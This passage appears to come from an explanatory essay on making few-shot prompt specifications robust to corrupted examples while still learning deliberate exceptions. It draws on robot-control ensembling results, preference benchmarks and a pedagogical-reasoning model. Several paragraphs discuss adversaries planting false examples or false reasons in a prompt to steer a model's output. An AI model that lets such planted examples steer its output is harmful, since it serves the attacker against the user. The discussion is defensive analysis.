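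Breakdown has been measured directly in robot control. Some robots repeatedly plan their next few movements, so each movement has seven or eight predictions, which are usually combined by a weighted mean. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) replaced the mean with the median and corrupted some of the predictions. In 53,704 time steps with fewer than half of the predictions corrupted, the median never left the range of the clean ones, while the mean left it 81% to 93% of the time. When exactly half were corrupted, the median left the range in 71% to 84% of cases, which is consistent with its theoretical breakdown point of one half.

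The median raised the success rate in one task from 33.5% to 67.5%. It also helped when the fault was accidental, such as a camera that sometimes sent blank frames. By comparison, adversarial training recovered 44% of the loss from a published attack, but only 7.3% after Jiang strengthened it.

Keeping the median within the range of the clean predictions doesn't guarantee success, though. In another task, an attack cut success to 65% by pushing the median steadily in one direction within that range. If every prediction shifts by the same amount, no method of this kind can detect the shift.

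### When the odd example is the point

All of these methods protect a specification by limiting the effect of a minority of examples, but sometimes those examples are correct. If the earlier 500-word summary of an inquiry report was deliberate, overriding it makes the specification wrong as well as more robust.

Better engineering can't remove this conflict, because a method that tolerates $m$ bad examples can't learn an exception from $m$ demonstrations. If a method's answer to some question never changes when up to $m$ examples are replaced, that holds whatever the replacements contain. Replacing $m$ examples in a prompt that has no exceptions with correct demonstrations of an exception therefore leaves the answer unchanged. For example, in a majority vote over nine one-example prompts, an exception shown once gets one vote, but it needs five.

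Si and Zhang similarly argue that if a careless user who wants 50 words every time and a careful user who wants an exception can produce the same five examples, any deterministic method must give both the same result, and one of them will be unhappy. The same problem arises in the generated tasks, where the vote would have discarded the only evidence of what the user wanted if the edited example had been genuine.

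An exception, like the lone twenty-page document earlier, also can't be checked against the other examples. Wang, Levine and Feizi analyse a problem in which each of $m$ inputs has a label unrelated to the rest, and an adversary needs to corrupt only about $1/m$ of the data to control the answer for one of them. Copying the exception into every group would preserve it, but then one bad example could control every vote.

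Two benchmarks suggest that models already struggle with preferences that hold only in some circumstances. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models eight earlier conversations with a simulated user whose preferences depended on context, and the models had to infer which preference applied to a new request. In one case, a researcher wanted to emphasise classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another.

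The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found 65% of the user's preferences, and 49% of the preferences it inferred were correct. When it saw only the conversations that shared the new request's context, these figures rose to 85% and 70%. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, 86% relied on a preference from the wrong context. Much of the difficulty is therefore deciding which examples are relevant, and a vote over all eight conversations would skip that step.

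*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight newer models with preferences stated outright. Each of its 1,227 pairs placed the same preference and request in two situations, only one of which called for the preference. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one of the two situations, the user has just enough credit for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the urn coffee when choosing from a list of replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

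That pattern was typical. In free answers, the models applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and handled both situations properly in only 4% to 18%. They stuck to a general preference where an exception was due, which is the opposite of overreacting to one odd example. A method that gives minority examples less weight would probably make this worse.

### Telling exceptions from errors

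The examples alone can't settle the question, but how someone chose them is evidence too. Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths analysed this in *A Rational Account of Pedagogical Reasoning* (2014). In their model, a teacher picks the examples $d$ that will best convey a rule $h$, and a learner interprets them knowing that the teacher did so:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\propto P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d),\qquad P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)\propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\,P(h).$$

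A user who wants an exception will make sure to show it, because nobody could learn it otherwise. Suppose that 1% of documents are inquiry reports, 2% of users want longer summaries of them, and 5% of summaries are mistakes. A prompt has five examples, and one is an inquiry report with a 500-word summary. If the user picked the documents at random, an inquiry report would turn up in only 5% of prompts, and the long summary is about 2.5 times as likely to be a mistake as an exception. If users who want the exception always include it, the long summary in the same prompt is about 8 times as likely to be an exception as a mistake.

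By the same reasoning, an odd output for an ordinary document is probably an error, since a teacher would have no reason to choose that document to illustrate an exception. An adversary can exploit this by attaching a false output to an unusual input, where it will look deliberate and have the most leverage.

More examples help only if they distinguish between the two readings. Another ordinary report with a 50-word summary fits both. A second inquiry report with a long summary is strong evidence that inquiry reports are an exception, because with a 5% error rate it is at least 19 times as likely if they are an exception as it is if the long summaries are independent mistakes. If both long summaries came from the same careless copy and paste, the second adds almost nothing.

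Giving the reason for an unusual example can help more than adding a second example. A note such as "This one is longer because the committee needs every finding" makes it unlikely that the length is a pasting error, and it indicates which other documents should be longer too. But an adversary who can plant an example can also include a false reason, so reasons are more useful for telling mistakes from intended exceptions than for preventing attacks.

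Users can also put the exception in the instruction and keep the examples for the general rule, but models don't always follow such instructions well. Lu, Wu and Zhang tested a stricter instruction that distinguished whether a preference was true from whether it applied. With this instruction, Claude Opus 5 wrongly chose the preference-based reply 3.6% of the time, down from 11.5%, but seven of the eight models became less likely to use the preference when they should. In free answers, GPT-6 Astra handled both situations correctly in 27% of pairs, up from 18%, and still applied the preference in both situations in 54% of pairs.

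The remaining option is to ask. Let $p$ be the probability that the odd example is a real exception, $c_e$ the cost of ignoring a real exception, and $c_m$ the cost of following a mistake. Without asking, the better of the two choices has an expected cost of

$$\min\big(p\,c_e,\ (1-p)\,c_m\big),$$

so a question with a reliable answer is worthwhile if it costs the user less than that. When the two costs are equal, a question is worth up to half the cost of an error at even odds, but only 11% of it at 8 to 1.

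Si and Zhang recommend warning the user or requesting more examples when the evidence barely favours one rule. However, a warning triggered by a close vote will miss most exceptions, because an exception shown once among nine examples loses by 8 to 1. A better trigger is a new input that resembles the odd example, since the two readings give different answers for that input. The assistant could then ask how long the summary of this inquiry report should be, and the user's answer would provide the missing second example of that kind.
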